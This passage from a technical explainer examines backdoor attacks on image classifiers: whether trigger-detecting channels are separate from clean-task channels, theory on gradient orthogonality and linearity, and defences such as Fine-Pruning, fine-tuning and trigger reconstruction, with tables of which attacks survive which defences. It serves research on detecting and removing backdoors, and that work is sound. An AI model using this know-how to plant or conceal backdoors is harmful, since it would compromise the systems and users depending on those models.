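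A small average drop in accuracy can hide a larger drop in a single class, as Zhou and colleagues showed for ordinary networks. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so if the whole drop of about 0.7 points came from the target class, accuracy on that class would have fallen by about 7 points. In that case, the removed channels might include some that help recognise real airplanes. Reporting accuracy on the target class separately would test this.

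For the all-to-all attack, where separation seemed least likely, removing channels at the same setting still cut attack success from 93.9% to 1.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 93.7%. This is probably because this attack also depends on detecting the trigger. Without the channels that detect it, the network gives a dog image with the trigger its ordinary label, regardless of which channels it had used to shift the label. The result supports the idea that separate channels detect the trigger, but the channels that shift the labels could still be the ones that recognise the objects.

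Zheng and colleagues varied u for five attacks. The clean-label attack had the narrowest gap between the value of u at which the backdoor failed and the value at which clean accuracy began to fall. They suggest that its trigger channels had less extreme scores than those of other attacks. The gap would also be narrow if the backdoor shared more channels with normal classification. Ranking the channels by TAC could help separate the two explanations, because it would remove errors in the score but not the sharing.

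At the lowest values of u, nearly all the channels were gone, and the success rate of some attacks rose back to 100%, presumably because the damaged network was assigning the target label to almost every input.

Experiments with true TAC are especially useful for understanding why a defence failed. Defences that have only clean data must estimate which channels respond to the trigger, and Iwahana and colleagues note that even recent ones identify high-TAC units with limited success. A backdoor may therefore survive pruning because the defence removed the wrong channels, even if the trigger and normal classification use different channels.

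*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by using the real trigger to rank channels. It tests Grond, an attack designed to resist defences that examine a network's parameters, on a ResNet-18. Few channels in the layer before the classifier had unusually high TAC, and removing those that did lowered clean accuracy. The paper concludes that Grond's backdoor is spread over many channels, which a defender cannot easily separate from those used for normal classification. However, TAC measures a channel's response to the trigger rather than its influence on the output, so ranking channels by the change in backdoor loss might still separate them better.

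The same paper also added random noise to the weights. As the noise increased, clean accuracy fell but attack success remained high. This doesn't establish the second half of a double dissociation, because noise affects all the weights at once and so doesn't identify separate channels. The backdoor may just be more robust to general damage, or the noisy network may assign many images to the target class with or without the trigger.

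These removals all test whether a backdoor depends on the removed channels, not whether a few channels are enough to produce it. Backdoors placed by hand in a few channels show that a few can be enough, but training on poisoned images doesn't necessarily confine a backdoor to so few.

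## Why training tends to keep the two tasks apart

The training objective doesn't require separate channels for normal classification and the trigger. If the trigger often ends up with its own channels, the cause must be how networks learn or how the trigger relates to ordinary images.

### Spare capacity

The oldest explanation is that networks can learn more than the clean task requires. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) argued that a successful backdoor implies "spare learning capacity", because the network learns the backdoor in addition to the clean task, and connected this capacity with channels that are dormant on clean images. The existence of spare capacity is hard to dispute, but it doesn't have to be in dormant channels. It could also consist of unused combinations of channels that are active on clean images.

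Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, made this idea precise for two-class classifiers. Their definition considers a family of classifiers, one of which labels ordinary data correctly, and k separate sets of inputs. The family can memorize these sets if, for every way of assigning one label to each set, it contains a classifier that gives those labels and still labels ordinary data correctly with probability 1. The largest possible k is the family's memorization capacity. In their framework, a backdoor is possible if and only if this capacity is above zero.

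Suppose the bottom right pixel is black, with value 0, in every clean image. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the weight on this pixel never affects the output for a clean image. Training can make that weight large enough to decide the label whenever an attacker brightens the pixel. More generally, Manoj and Blum proved that poisoning can put a backdoor into a linear classifier if the clean data occupy fewer dimensions than the classifier has weights. With enough unused dimensions, even a randomly chosen trigger direction works with high probability.

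They describe the result as "learning two classifiers in one", which resembles the two merged networks that Gu and colleagues imagined. But a linear classifier has no hidden channels to divide between the two tasks. Spare capacity explains why a backdoor need not reduce clean accuracy, but it doesn't explain why the backdoor would occupy particular channels.

*Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) reports training settings that produced models with both high accuracy on clean data and resistance to backdoors. For small triggers, Manoj and Blum proved that a linear classifier with a suitable limit on its weights cannot fit a training set without error if enough of it is poisoned.

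### The backdoor is usually learned early

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) compared the training loss on clean and poisoned images under nine attacks. In the first few epochs (passes through the training set), the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images in every case. It fell fastest for the attacks with the highest success rates.

Networks probably learn the trigger quickly because poisoned images usually share a pattern and a label, whereas pictures of dogs differ greatly and so pull the weights in many directions. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, supports this explanation. It found that poisoned images produced larger gradients, which give the change in loss for a small change in each weight, and that these gradients had a higher signal-to-noise ratio, especially early in training. In some BadNets runs, however, the loss fell more slowly on poisoned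 images than on clean ones, perhaps because the random alterations applied to images during training disrupted the small patch.

In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) built a theory on this difference in speed. They treated poisoning as continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another and may forget the earlier ones. The backdoor is the first task and clean classification is the second. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger, attack success reached 100% by epoch 10, when clean accuracy was 71%. By epoch 100, clean accuracy was 94% and attack success was still 100%.

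The two stages overlap considerably. The network finished learning the backdoor first, but by epoch 10 it had already made about 73% of its eventual gain in clean accuracy over the 10% that guessing gives on CIFAR-10.

Zhang and colleagues tested the two-stage account by training another network on the poisoned dataset for 10 epochs and then on clean images alone for 100. Attack success stayed at 100%, and clean accuracy reached 91%. This shows that a backdoor can survive 100 epochs of training without poisoned images. The experiment is a weaker test of learning the tasks in sequence, because the network had already partly learned the clean task, with 73% accuracy, when the second stage began.

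### Measuring orthogonality and linearity

Zhang and colleagues proposed that the backdoor survives because learning the clean task changes the weights in directions that hardly affect it. They measured this property, orthogonality, as the angle between two gradients:

angle = arccos[ g_b · g_c / (‖g_b‖ ‖g_c‖) ]

Here g_b is the average gradient of the loss over a batch of triggered images, and g_c is the average over a batch of clean images. Each has one entry per weight in the network. When the angle between them is 90°, a very small gradient step on the clean loss leaves the backdoor loss unchanged. At a smaller angle, the same step lowers both losses, and at a larger angle, it raises the backdoor loss.

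Their other property, linearity, is how closely a linear map approximates the network's mapping from triggered inputs to the target output. To measure it, they selected the 3% of neurons in each layer that contributed most on triggered images, added random noise to this sub-network's inputs, and fitted a linear regression to predict the changes in output from the changes in input. The score is the regression's R², which is 1 if the predictions are perfect. They expected high scores because a trigger drives some neurons far above zero, where ReLU passes values on unchanged. The score covers only the selected neurons, so it doesn't show that the rest of the network is irrelevant to the backdoor.

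The table gives both scores after 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and the attack success that remained after each of four defences. Fine-pruning and ANP remove channels, while NAD and SEAM retrain the network to unlearn the backdoor. Before the defences, every attack in the table succeeded on at least 94% of triggered images. Zhang and colleagues tested 14 attacks but gave no scores for the clean-label attack.

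| Attack | Angle | Linearity | After fine-pruning | After NAD | After ANP | After SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 79° | 0.99 | 2% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| TrojanNN | 75° | 1.00 | 2% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Dynamic | 74° | 0.99 | 0% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Lira | 73° | 1.00 | 60% | 100% | 22% | 2% |
| Blend | 73° | 1.00 | 6% | 2% | 14% | 2% |
| SIG | 72° | 0.77 | 79% | 96% | 1% | 0% |
| Input-aware | 71° | 0.99 | 2% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
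| Invisible | 70° | 1.00 | 0% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| WaNet | 65° | 0.82 | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| DFST | 64° | 0.79 | 0% | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Instagram | 62° | 0.82 | 1% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Reflection | 61° | 0.88 | 100% | 99% | 94% | 27% |
| Composite | 43° | 0.68 | 91% | 94% | 95% | 52% |
| Clean-label | – | – | 4% | 4% | 18% | 23% |

A network without a backdoor scored 42° and 0.47. The composite attack, whose trigger combines ordinary image features, had almost the same angle.

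### How well the scores predict defences

Zhang and colleagues concluded that defences are weakest against attacks with low orthogonality or low linearity. The two attacks with the smallest angles, Composite and Reflection, were the hardest to remove, but among the others the angle is a poor predictor of which attacks survive. Lira and SIG largely survived fine-pruning and NAD despite angles above 70°, while fine-pruning almost eliminated WaNet, DFST and Instagram, all with angles of 65° or less. The angles for Instagram and Reflection differ by just over one degree, yet after fine-pruning Instagram's success rate was 1% and Reflection's was 100%.

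Linearity doesn't account for the exceptions. Lira's score was 1.00, and SIG's was close to that of DFST, which fine-pruning removed.

The remaining defences try to detect backdoored networks or poisoned images, and Zhang and colleagues expected high linearity to help them. Results from one detector, which examines a network's weights, fit this expectation fairly well, though they cover only three attacks. The detector separated backdoored from clean networks perfectly for a patch trigger, with an area under the ROC curve of 1.00, but scored 0.84 for Blend and 0.62 for WaNet, where 0.5 is chance. Results from activation clustering fit the expectation less well. On CIFAR-10, it found all the poisoned images from DFST, which has low linearity, and none from Dynamic, which has high linearity.

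They also studied triggers that work only on images of one class. Such a backdoor cannot depend on a trigger detector alone, because the network must also recognise the class, and it may reuse its ordinary features to do so. The angles fell to between 47° and 53°, compared with about 79° for an ordinary patch. Fine-pruning also became less effective, but by very different amounts, leaving 7% attack success when the patch turned airplanes into automobiles, 50% when it turned cats into frogs, and 9% when it turned horses into trucks. The horse-to-truck backdoor had the smallest angle of the three. A lower angle may therefore indicate more sharing, but it doesn't predict how well a particular backdoor will resist pruning.

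### The theorem that the backdoor persists

Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, learning the clean task leaves the backdoor intact. Let θ_b be the network's weights once it has learned the backdoor, and θ_c its weights after it has learned the clean task. The proof replaces the network f with a linear approximation around θ_b:

f(x, θ_c) = f(x, θ_b) + ∇f(x, θ_b) · (θ_c − θ_b)

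The gradient ∇f gives the change in the network's output for a small change in each weight. The proof then assumes that, for every triggered training image x_b, this gradient is exactly perpendicular to the total change in the weights, θ_c − θ_b. The last term is then zero, so

f(x_b, θ_c) = f(x_b, θ_b)

and the network's output on each of those images is the same as before. The algebra is correct, but the assumption does nearly all the work. In a linear approximation, "the change is perpendicular to the gradient" is another way of saying "the change doesn't affect the output".

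The linear approximation is best for very wide networks whose weights move only a little. In a tiny network with one weight in each of two layers, the output for an input of 1 is w₁ × w₂. At w₁ = w₂ = 1 the gradient is (1, 1). Moving the weights to 1.1 and 0.9 is a step perpendicular to this gradient, and it changes the output only from 1 to 0.99. Moving them to 2 and 0 is a larger step in the same direction, but the output falls to 0. The weights of a ResNet-18 whose clean accuracy rises from 71% to 94% may well move too far for the approximation to hold.

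The measured angles are also some way below 90°. Zhang and colleagues followed earlier work in treating about 70° as orthogonal for deep networks. The cosine of 70° is 0.34, while two random directions among the roughly 11 million weights of a ResNet-18 would typically have a cosine of about 0.0003. The two gradients are therefore far more aligned than they would be by chance. Because the angles are below 90°, a small step on the clean task should slightly strengthen the backdoor rather than leave it unchanged. That could help a backdoor persist, but for a different reason than the theorem gives.

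The theorem and the measurements also involve different quantities. The theorem concerns the gradient of the network's output on each triggered image and the total change in weights over the whole clean stage, whereas the measured angle is between loss gradients averaged over many images at a single moment. Averaged gradients can be perpendicular even when the gradients for individual images are not, and the clean gradient can change direction many times in 90 epochs.

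A second theorem drops exact orthogonality. It bounds the squared error on triggered images after the clean stage:

final backdoor error ≤ 2 × initial backdoor error + 2 × mean squared change in output

The second term is small if the output gradients for clean images overlap little with those for triggered ones. The derivation assumes at least as many clean images as weights, but this conflicts with the paper's assumption that the network is overparameterised, meaning that it has more weights than it needs to fit the data. The conflict can be resolved because gradient descent in an overparameterised linear model reaches the solution nearest to its starting point, which gives a bound of the same form. But the bound also contains a factor that becomes very large when clean images have similar gradients, so a small overlap between clean and triggered gradients doesn't guarantee a small error.

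Experiments show that whether a backdoor persists depends on what the network learns next. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) describes a ResNet-18 that learned CIFAR-10 as a series of separate tasks, with the trigger present only in the first. The BadNets, dynamic and clean-label backdoors did not persist, even though the training method was designed to prevent forgetting. In the sequential test by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, the later stage repeated the same clean task.

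### Orthogonal gradients in a shared channel

Even perfectly orthogonal gradients would not show that the tasks use separate channels. Suppose a channel has two weights and provides the only evidence for "airplane". One weight multiplies a signal for wings and the other a signal for the trigger patch:

channel output = w₁ × wings + w₂ × patch

A clean photograph of an airplane has wings = 1 and patch = 0, while a triggered photograph of a dog has wings = 0 and patch = 1. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is (1, 0) for the airplane and (0, 1) for the dog, so the angle between them is 90°. Training can therefore adjust the wings weight, w₁, without affecting the backdoor. But if both weights are 1, switching off the channel removes the evidence for real airplanes along with the backdoor, so the channel is shared according to the lesion test. Li and colleagues suggested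 this arrangement for shared filters.

The same thing can happen across channels. If two channels have one weight each, a clean gradient of (1, 1) and a backdoor gradient of (1, −1) are 90° apart, even though each weight affects both tasks.

If the two tasks depended on entirely separate weights, every term in g_b · g_c would be zero and the angle would be 90°. The 79° measured for BadNets therefore rules out a complete separation of weights across the network, but the network could still have some trigger channels. Comparing the gradients channel by channel would be more informative than a single angle.

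The angle also increases with network size. Zhang and colleagues measured 60°, 69° and 76° in three small networks with four, six and eight convolutional layers. This fits the spare-capacity explanation, since a larger network has more room to learn the trigger without disturbing the clean task. However, random directions also become closer to perpendicular as the number of weights grows, so a larger angle does not necessarily mean that training has organised the tasks differently.

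### What researchers have proved for simple models

The clearest proof that training can separate the tasks concerns linear models. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, considered a direction that clean data never use, such as the pixel that is always black. Write the classifier's weights as w = c + a·u, where u is the unused direction, a is a number, and c is perpendicular to u. Training minimises the errors plus a penalty on ‖w‖², the squared size of the weights. For a clean image x, the component along u is zero, so

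w · x = c · x

A poisoned example that lies entirely along u, with length r, gives

w · (r·u) = a·r

The penalty divides in the same way, since ‖w‖² = ‖c‖² + a². The objective is a sum of two parts, one containing only c and the other only a, so training solves two independent problems. Peinemann and colleagues proved that the best classifier trained with the poisoned example gives the same output on every clean input as the best classifier trained without it. They also proved the equivalent result for linear regression.

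Real poisoned images, however, contain both an object and the trigger. A dog image with the trigger, labelled "airplane", gives misleading evidence about dogs, so it can also affect c. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) analyses this situation for linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights. The data has two classes, each a Gaussian cloud, and about as many dimensions as training examples. The trigger's strength in training, α, varies, while the test trigger stays fixed.

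With α = 0, the poisoned images are simply mislabelled clean ones, and they distort the classifier. A strong trigger makes them so easy to recognise that they soon contribute almost nothing to the loss, and the classifier can fit the clean data more freely. Flynn and colleagues proved for squared loss that the weights align better with the true difference between the classes as α grows, which raises clean accuracy. The weights' alignment with the trigger, however, rises and then falls:

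alignment with trigger = Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C are positive constants. Attack success therefore peaks at an intermediate training strength. A small weight is enough to classify a very strong trigger, but it may not be enough for the weaker one used in testing. Flynn and colleagues saw the same rise in clean accuracy and the same peak in attack success in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes.

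For squared loss, the most effective trigger direction is provably the one in which clean data vary least. The extreme case is a direction in which clean data don't vary at all. Gu and colleagues came close to this by putting their digit triggers in a corner that is normally black. Photographs rarely have a constant pixel, but neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so a sharp, fine-grained pattern can still lie in a direction with little variation. WaNet's warp is harder to fit into this theory because it changes pixel values differently in each picture.

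These are linear models, which can put weight on a trigger but cannot develop a new feature to detect it. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, studied the smallest step beyond them, a single neuron with a squared term:

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

The squared term responds to large values along the direction u, and β controls its strength. Training on clean data alone sets β to zero. Adding poisoned examples makes β nonzero if u overlaps with the trigger, so the poison creates a trigger detector that isn't needed for the clean task. Clean accuracy changes little, only in proportion to π², where π is the poisoned fraction of the source class. When π is 1%, π² is 0.0001.

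The detector also makes the attack easier. In the linear version of the model, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate scales as π^(−1/2), so an attacker with 100 times fewer poisoned examples needs a trigger 10 times stronger. With the squared term, the required strength scales as π^(−1/4), so the same attacker needs a trigger only about 3.2 times stronger. This is a reason for caution about the persistence theorem, because a network that stays close to its linear approximation cannot learn new features in this way.

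The exact results assume Gaussian data and a direction u already aligned with the trigger as well as possible. When Seddik and Seddik also trained u, its overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum. Their detector is a term inside one neuron, not a separate channel. Peinemann and colleagues cover ReLU networks with many neurons and prove that, under certain conditions, one poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. However, their result that the clean outputs stay identical applies only to linear models.

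### When the trigger resembles a class

The separation in these models depends on the trigger being largely unrelated to the features that distinguish the classes. Flynn and colleagues assume this, which is often reasonable in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. But the assumption may fail if an attacker doesn't choose the trigger at random.

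In the linear classifier, suppose the corner pixel is sometimes bright in clean photographs. If it is bright mostly in pictures of a class other than the target, such as dogs, increasing its weight towards "airplane" helps the backdoor but makes dogs harder to recognise. If it is bright mostly in pictures of airplanes, the target class, the same weight helps with both tasks. This encourages the two tasks to share the weight, and removing it harms both.

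The model of Seddik and Seddik shows how far a correlated trigger can get without any poisoning. With no poisoned data, the probability that a triggered image receives the target label is

Φ(−S − αTρ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, S is the strength of the class signal, and αT is the strength of the trigger relative to the noise in the data. The correlation ρ is negative when the trigger points towards the target class. With S = 1.5 and αT = 2, a trigger with ρ = 0 succeeds on 7% of images, which is about the clean error rate. The success rate rises to 31% at ρ = −0.5 and falls to 0.6% at ρ = +0.5, where the trigger makes an image look more like its true class. Seddik and Seddik don't count the ρ = −0.5 case as a backdoor, because the clean classifier is responding to features it already uses.

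In this model, correlation doesn't cause a first-order loss of clean accuracy, whatever the value of ρ, so good clean accuracy is not evidence that the trigger and the class use different features. The guarantee of Peinemann and colleagues also weakens when clean data use the trigger's direction, because they can then only bound the poisoned model's error on clean data, not show that its outputs are unchanged.

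Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, measured the resemblance between the two tasks from their data. They treat each task as a probability distribution over pairs of images and labels. The backdoor task's distribution includes both ordinary pairs and triggered images with the attacker's label. The distance between the tasks is

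d = max over h of [mean of h on the clean task − mean of h on the backdoor task]

where h can be any function that gives each pair a score between 0 and 1. Identical tasks have a distance of 0, and tasks with no pairs in common have a distance of 1. In practice, a neural network trained to tell the two sets of pairs apart can approximate the best h.

Tang and colleagues found that most existing attacks did little to reduce this distance because they didn't make both the inputs and the outputs resemble those of the clean task. Across four datasets and six detection methods, backdoors closer to the clean task were harder to detect. This is consistent with closer tasks sharing more of the network, but the distance doesn't directly measure whether they share channels. It also depends on how common the triggered images are. If they make up 10% of the backdoor distribution and never occur in ordinary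 data, the distance is 0.1, whether the trigger is a bright square or a faint warp.

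## Removing channels that clean images leave inactive

If a backdoor uses channels that clean images leave inactive, a defender might find it without ever seeing the trigger. Fine-Pruning (Liu et al., 2018) applies this idea by removing the channels that are least active on clean images, then fine-tuning the rest of the network. It is meant for someone who has paid an outside company to train a network and has kept back some clean images to check the result.

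### How the method works

The defender runs the clean images through the network and records the average activation of every channel in the last convolutional layer. The defender then removes channels one at a time, starting with the least active, measures clean accuracy after each removal, and stops when it falls below a preset limit. Liu and colleagues pruned only this layer because later layers represent features more sparsely, so removing a channel there has a larger effect on the network's behaviour.

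Pruning only requires running the network. Fine-tuning takes more computation, but it starts from the existing weights, so it is much quicker than training from scratch. Fine-tuning AlexNet took Liu and colleagues less than an hour, whereas full training can take more than six days.

The ranking uses no information about the trigger, so it can work only if trigger channels are less active on clean images than the channels that normal classification needs. Gu and colleagues had seen such channels in their traffic-sign network, and Liu and colleagues replicated the finding in a face network and a speech network. In the face network's last convolutional layer, a few channels were clearly active on triggered images and inactive on clean ones.

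### Three networks and three phases

The face network, a DeepID network, recognised 1,283 people. Its trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses, which made the network identify any wearer as one target person. The speech network was an AlexNet that recognised spoken digits from spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. Its trigger was a noise pattern that made it report the next digit up, which is an all-to-all attack. The third network was Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign detector, with their untargeted attack.

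For the traffic signs, Liu and colleagues defined attack success by comparing two accuracies:

attack success = 1 − (accuracy on triggered signs / accuracy on clean signs)

Before any defence, clean accuracy was 84.9% and attack success 99.1%, so the network classified fewer than 1% of triggered signs correctly.

As Liu and colleagues pruned each network, the results went through roughly three phases. The first channels they removed were active on neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changed nothing. The next were active only on triggered inputs, and removing them lowered attack success but not clean accuracy. The last were active on clean inputs, and removing them lowered clean accuracy too.

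In the second phase, attack success fell abruptly once between 68% and 82% of the layer's channels had been removed, while clean accuracy stayed close to its original value. The speech network's last convolutional layer has 256 channels, so that range would be 174 to 210 channels.

A defender without the trigger can't observe this collapse, so the method relies on clean accuracy starting to fall only after the backdoor has failed. When Liu and colleagues stopped pruning at a loss of just over four points of clean accuracy, attack success had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The face network shows a clear single dissociation, because pruning disabled the backdoor while leaving normal classification mostly intact.

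It is less clear why pruning removes the unused channels before the trigger channels. If both groups were inactive on clean images, their average activations would all be zero and the ranking could not separate them. Perhaps the trigger channels respond faintly to clean images, as Gu and colleagues' amplification experiment suggested. Or the backdoor may be redundant and survive until nearly all its channels are gone, which would delay its collapse even if the order were random. Either way, the 68% to 82% is not an estimate of the backdoor's size, since many of those channels did nothing for either task.

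### Why fine-tuning should miss dormant channels

Liu and colleagues then compared fine-tuning alone with the full method. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success.

| Network | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 97.8%, 100% | 97.8%, 0% | 97.8%, 0% |
| Speech | 99.0%, 77.0% | 99.0%, 43.5% | 98.8%, 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 84.9%, 99.1% | 85.7%, 92.1% | 87.3%, 28.8% |

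Combining pruning with fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and on traffic signs it raised clean accuracy by 2.4 points. The remaining attack success rate of 28.8% on traffic signs means that the network classified about 62% of triggered signs correctly. Fine-tuning alone was a much weaker defense on speech and traffic signs.

Liu and colleagues explained this weakness by the way training updates weights. At one position in the image, a channel computes z = w · x + b from its inputs x, and ReLU turns this into the activation a = max(0, z). The gradient of the loss L with respect to the channel's weights is

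∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) · x if z is positive, and 0 if z is negative.

If a channel is inactive on every clean image, its pre-activation z is always negative, so the gradient is zero and fine-tuning doesn't change w or b. The weights from the channel to the next layer don't change either, because their gradients are proportional to the channel's output a, which is also zero. Fine-tuning should therefore preserve both the trigger detector and its link to the attacker's label. Pruning complements fine-tuning because it removes exactly the channels that fine-tuning can't change.

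But fine-tuning alone also eliminated the face backdoor, cutting attack success from 100% to 0% with no loss of clean accuracy. The dormant-channel explanation doesn't account for this, even though Liu and colleagues used the face network to illustrate dormant channels. The channels may have been only nearly dormant, or fine-tuning may have changed other weights that the backdoor needed. The gradient argument applies only to a dormant channel's own weights, so fine-tuning could still change the earlier filters that supply its inputs or the active channels that provide evidence for competing labels. Liu and colleagues did not test either possibility.

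*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), reported the opposite result for a similar face network. It also used a DeepID network with 1,283 people, but the trigger was a white square. One epoch of training on clean images reduced attack success only from 97.2% to 95.1%. Liu and colleagues had trained until the network converged, so the difference could be due to the amount of training, the trigger, or both.

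The learning rate also affects whether fine-tuning on clean images removes a backdoor. Sha, He and colleagues (2022) tested several rates on backdoored networks in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*. At a rate of 0.0001, attack success was still high after 100 epochs. At 0.001 it fell gradually, and at 0.1 the backdoor was gone within one epoch, although higher rates also reduced clean accuracy. A gradient of exactly zero would have no effect at any learning rate. So fine-tuning must have removed these backdoors by changing weights that did receive gradients, or by making dormant channels active on clean images through changes elsewhere.

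Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, fine-tuned a ResNet-18 variant that had been trained on CIFAR-10 with a Blend backdoor. After 100 epochs on 5% of the clean training data, attack success had fallen only from 97.7% to 82.2%. At the start of fine-tuning, they calculated the gradient for each of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer and sorted the channels by how strongly they responded to the trigger (TAC). The gradients were very small for all the channels, and no smaller for those that responded strongly.

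Zhu and colleagues suggest that the backdoor survives simply because the network already fits the clean images well. With the usual loss, the gradient with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives that class. If p is 0.99, the gradient is only −0.01, so every channel receives a weak signal. The measurement covers one attack and one batch of images, and a channel with high TAC need not be dormant on clean images. It doesn't refute Liu and colleagues' argument about dormant channels, but it shows that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning even when its channels aren't dormant.

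Fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor even with plenty of clean data. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) fine-tuned networks on all the available clean samples, and the backdoor loss still stayed low for most attacks, though not for BadNets. Moving the weights further from their starting values could weaken the backdoor while preserving clean performance. This is consistent with the effect of high learning rates and suggests that how far the weights move matters at least as much as which channels are dormant.

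Pruning before fine-tuning still helps on average. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison of ten attacks on CIFAR-10, mean attack success was 38.8% after fine-tuning alone and 21.7% after Fine-Pruning, which combines the two steps. Fine-Pruning did worse than fine-tuning alone on some attacks.

### Networks in which the two behaviours share channels

Liu and colleagues also trained a second version of each network in which clean and backdoor behaviour used the same channels. These channels made up about 16% of the last convolutional layer for faces, 3% for traffic signs and 15% for speech. Clean accuracy was close to that of the ordinary networks. Attack success was also similar for faces and speech, but about nine points lower for traffic signs.

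A channel can serve both tasks because ReLU's output has no upper limit. Suppose a channel averages 2 on clean images and 9 on triggered ones. Later layers can use the unusually large value to detect the trigger. Liu and colleagues also point out that a trigger could work by suppressing channels that clean images activate. Neither kind of backdoor needs a channel that is inactive on clean images, so ranking channels by clean activation would miss both.

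Pruning alone failed on all three networks. In the face network, clean accuracy fell first, and it was below 23% by the time the backdoor failed. In the speech network, clean accuracy and attack success fell together. Reducing attack success to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% in the ordinary network. In the traffic-sign network, clean accuracy fell while attack success stayed high.

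The face result resembles the second half of a double dissociation, because removing some channels damaged normal classification but spared the backdoor. It also implies that the two only partly shared channels, since the channels removed first mattered more to clean images than to triggered ones. However, Liu and colleagues don't report how often the damaged network gave the target label to people without the sunglasses, so it may have been giving that label without detecting the trigger.

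In these networks, the channels that carry the backdoor are now active on clean images, so fine-tuning on clean images produces gradients for their weights and can change them. The results only partly match this explanation. Each cell again gives clean accuracy followed by attack success.

| Network with shared channels | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 97.4%, 99.8% | 97.8%, 0% | 97.7%, 0% |
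| Speech | 98.8%, 78.0% | 98.8%, 52.0% | 98.6%, 0% |
| Traffic signs | 82.0%, 89.9% | 87.2%, 41.9% | 87.4%, 36.6% |

The traffic-sign results fit the gradient argument best. Fine-tuning alone left attack success at 41.9%, compared with 92.1% when the backdoor had its own channels. The face results don't help decide between the explanations, because fine-tuning removed both backdoors completely. In the speech network, fine-tuning was slightly less effective than when the backdoor had its own channels, leaving attack success at 52.0% instead of 43.5%. By the gradient argument, it should have been more effective.

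Pruning before fine-tuning eliminated the speech backdoor. This would be surprising if pruning removed only channels that were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs. But pruning continues until clean accuracy drops, so it may also have removed some active channels, leaving fewer that could carry the backdoor.

Despite these open questions, the experiment shows that a backdoor can work without channels of its own, even though ordinary training on poisoned data often produces them. Low activity on clean images is therefore a useful clue to where a backdoor might be, but a network without such inactive channels isn't necessarily safe. Fine-Pruning is also much less reliable against some newer attacks.

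### Other ways to choose the channels

Low activation on clean images is only indirect evidence that a channel serves a backdoor, since many inactive channels have nothing to do with one. Defenders can instead look for channels that respond to the trigger, but they don't have the trigger and need a substitute. For each class, Wang and colleagues searched for the smallest pattern that made the network assign other images to that class. If one class needed an unusually small pattern, they treated it as the target class and the pattern as a reconstruction of the trigger. They then removed channels, starting with those whose activation differed most between clean images and images carrying the pattern, until the network no longer responded to the pattern.

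In four networks with BadNets backdoors, pruning the last convolutional layer in this order reduced attack success to below 1% while lowering clean accuracy by less than 0.8 points. It removed at most 8% of the channels. Liu and colleagues used different networks, but the contrast with their 68% to 82% supports the view that much of what Fine-Pruning removes is unrelated to the backdoor.

Wang and colleagues first tried removing units from the penultimate layer, which gave worse results. In the face network, reducing attack success to 1.6% lowered clean accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%. They attributed this to the layer having only 160 units, in which clean and backdoor activity were heavily mixed. This is consistent with normal classification and the backdoor merging in the later layers.

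Wang and colleagues also ran a rare test of sufficiency in the penultimate layer. They kept the 1% of units that responded most to the trigger, silenced the rest, and found that the attack still worked. In the network for German traffic signs, that 1% is about five units. A few units were therefore enough for the backdoor, but disabling it in the same network required removing nearly 30% of the layer's units, because lower-ranked ones could also carry it. Running the silenced network on images without the trigger would strengthen the sufficiency result.

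The method depends on the reconstructed trigger activating the same channels as the real one. In a network with a Trojan backdoor, the units that responded most to the reconstructed trigger barely overlapped with those that responded most to the real one. Pruning 30% of the units reduced the success rate of the reconstructed trigger to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

Xu and colleagues, who prune by peak activation in the reverse of Fine-Pruning's order, also used reconstructed triggers. They chose peak activation because it distinguished triggered images better than total activation did. They started with a cutoff of 32.3, the highest activation on any clean image, but got the best results at 7 and 6. Those values are well within the ordinary range of activation on clean images, which may be why clean accuracy fell.

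It is unclear whether better rankings have improved pruning much overall. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) compared 16 defences in 122,236 experiments and found that no later pruning method improved on Fine-Pruning's median performance. Four came close, but these four and Fine-Pruning all failed badly in some settings. The comparison does not isolate the effect of how channels are chosen, because Fine-Pruning includes fine-tuning and some of the other methods do not. Researchers still use Fine-Pruning as a baseline. For example, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies it to models that process images and text, pruning as much as possible while keeping clean performance within 2.5% of its original level.

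### Starting from the channels that matter

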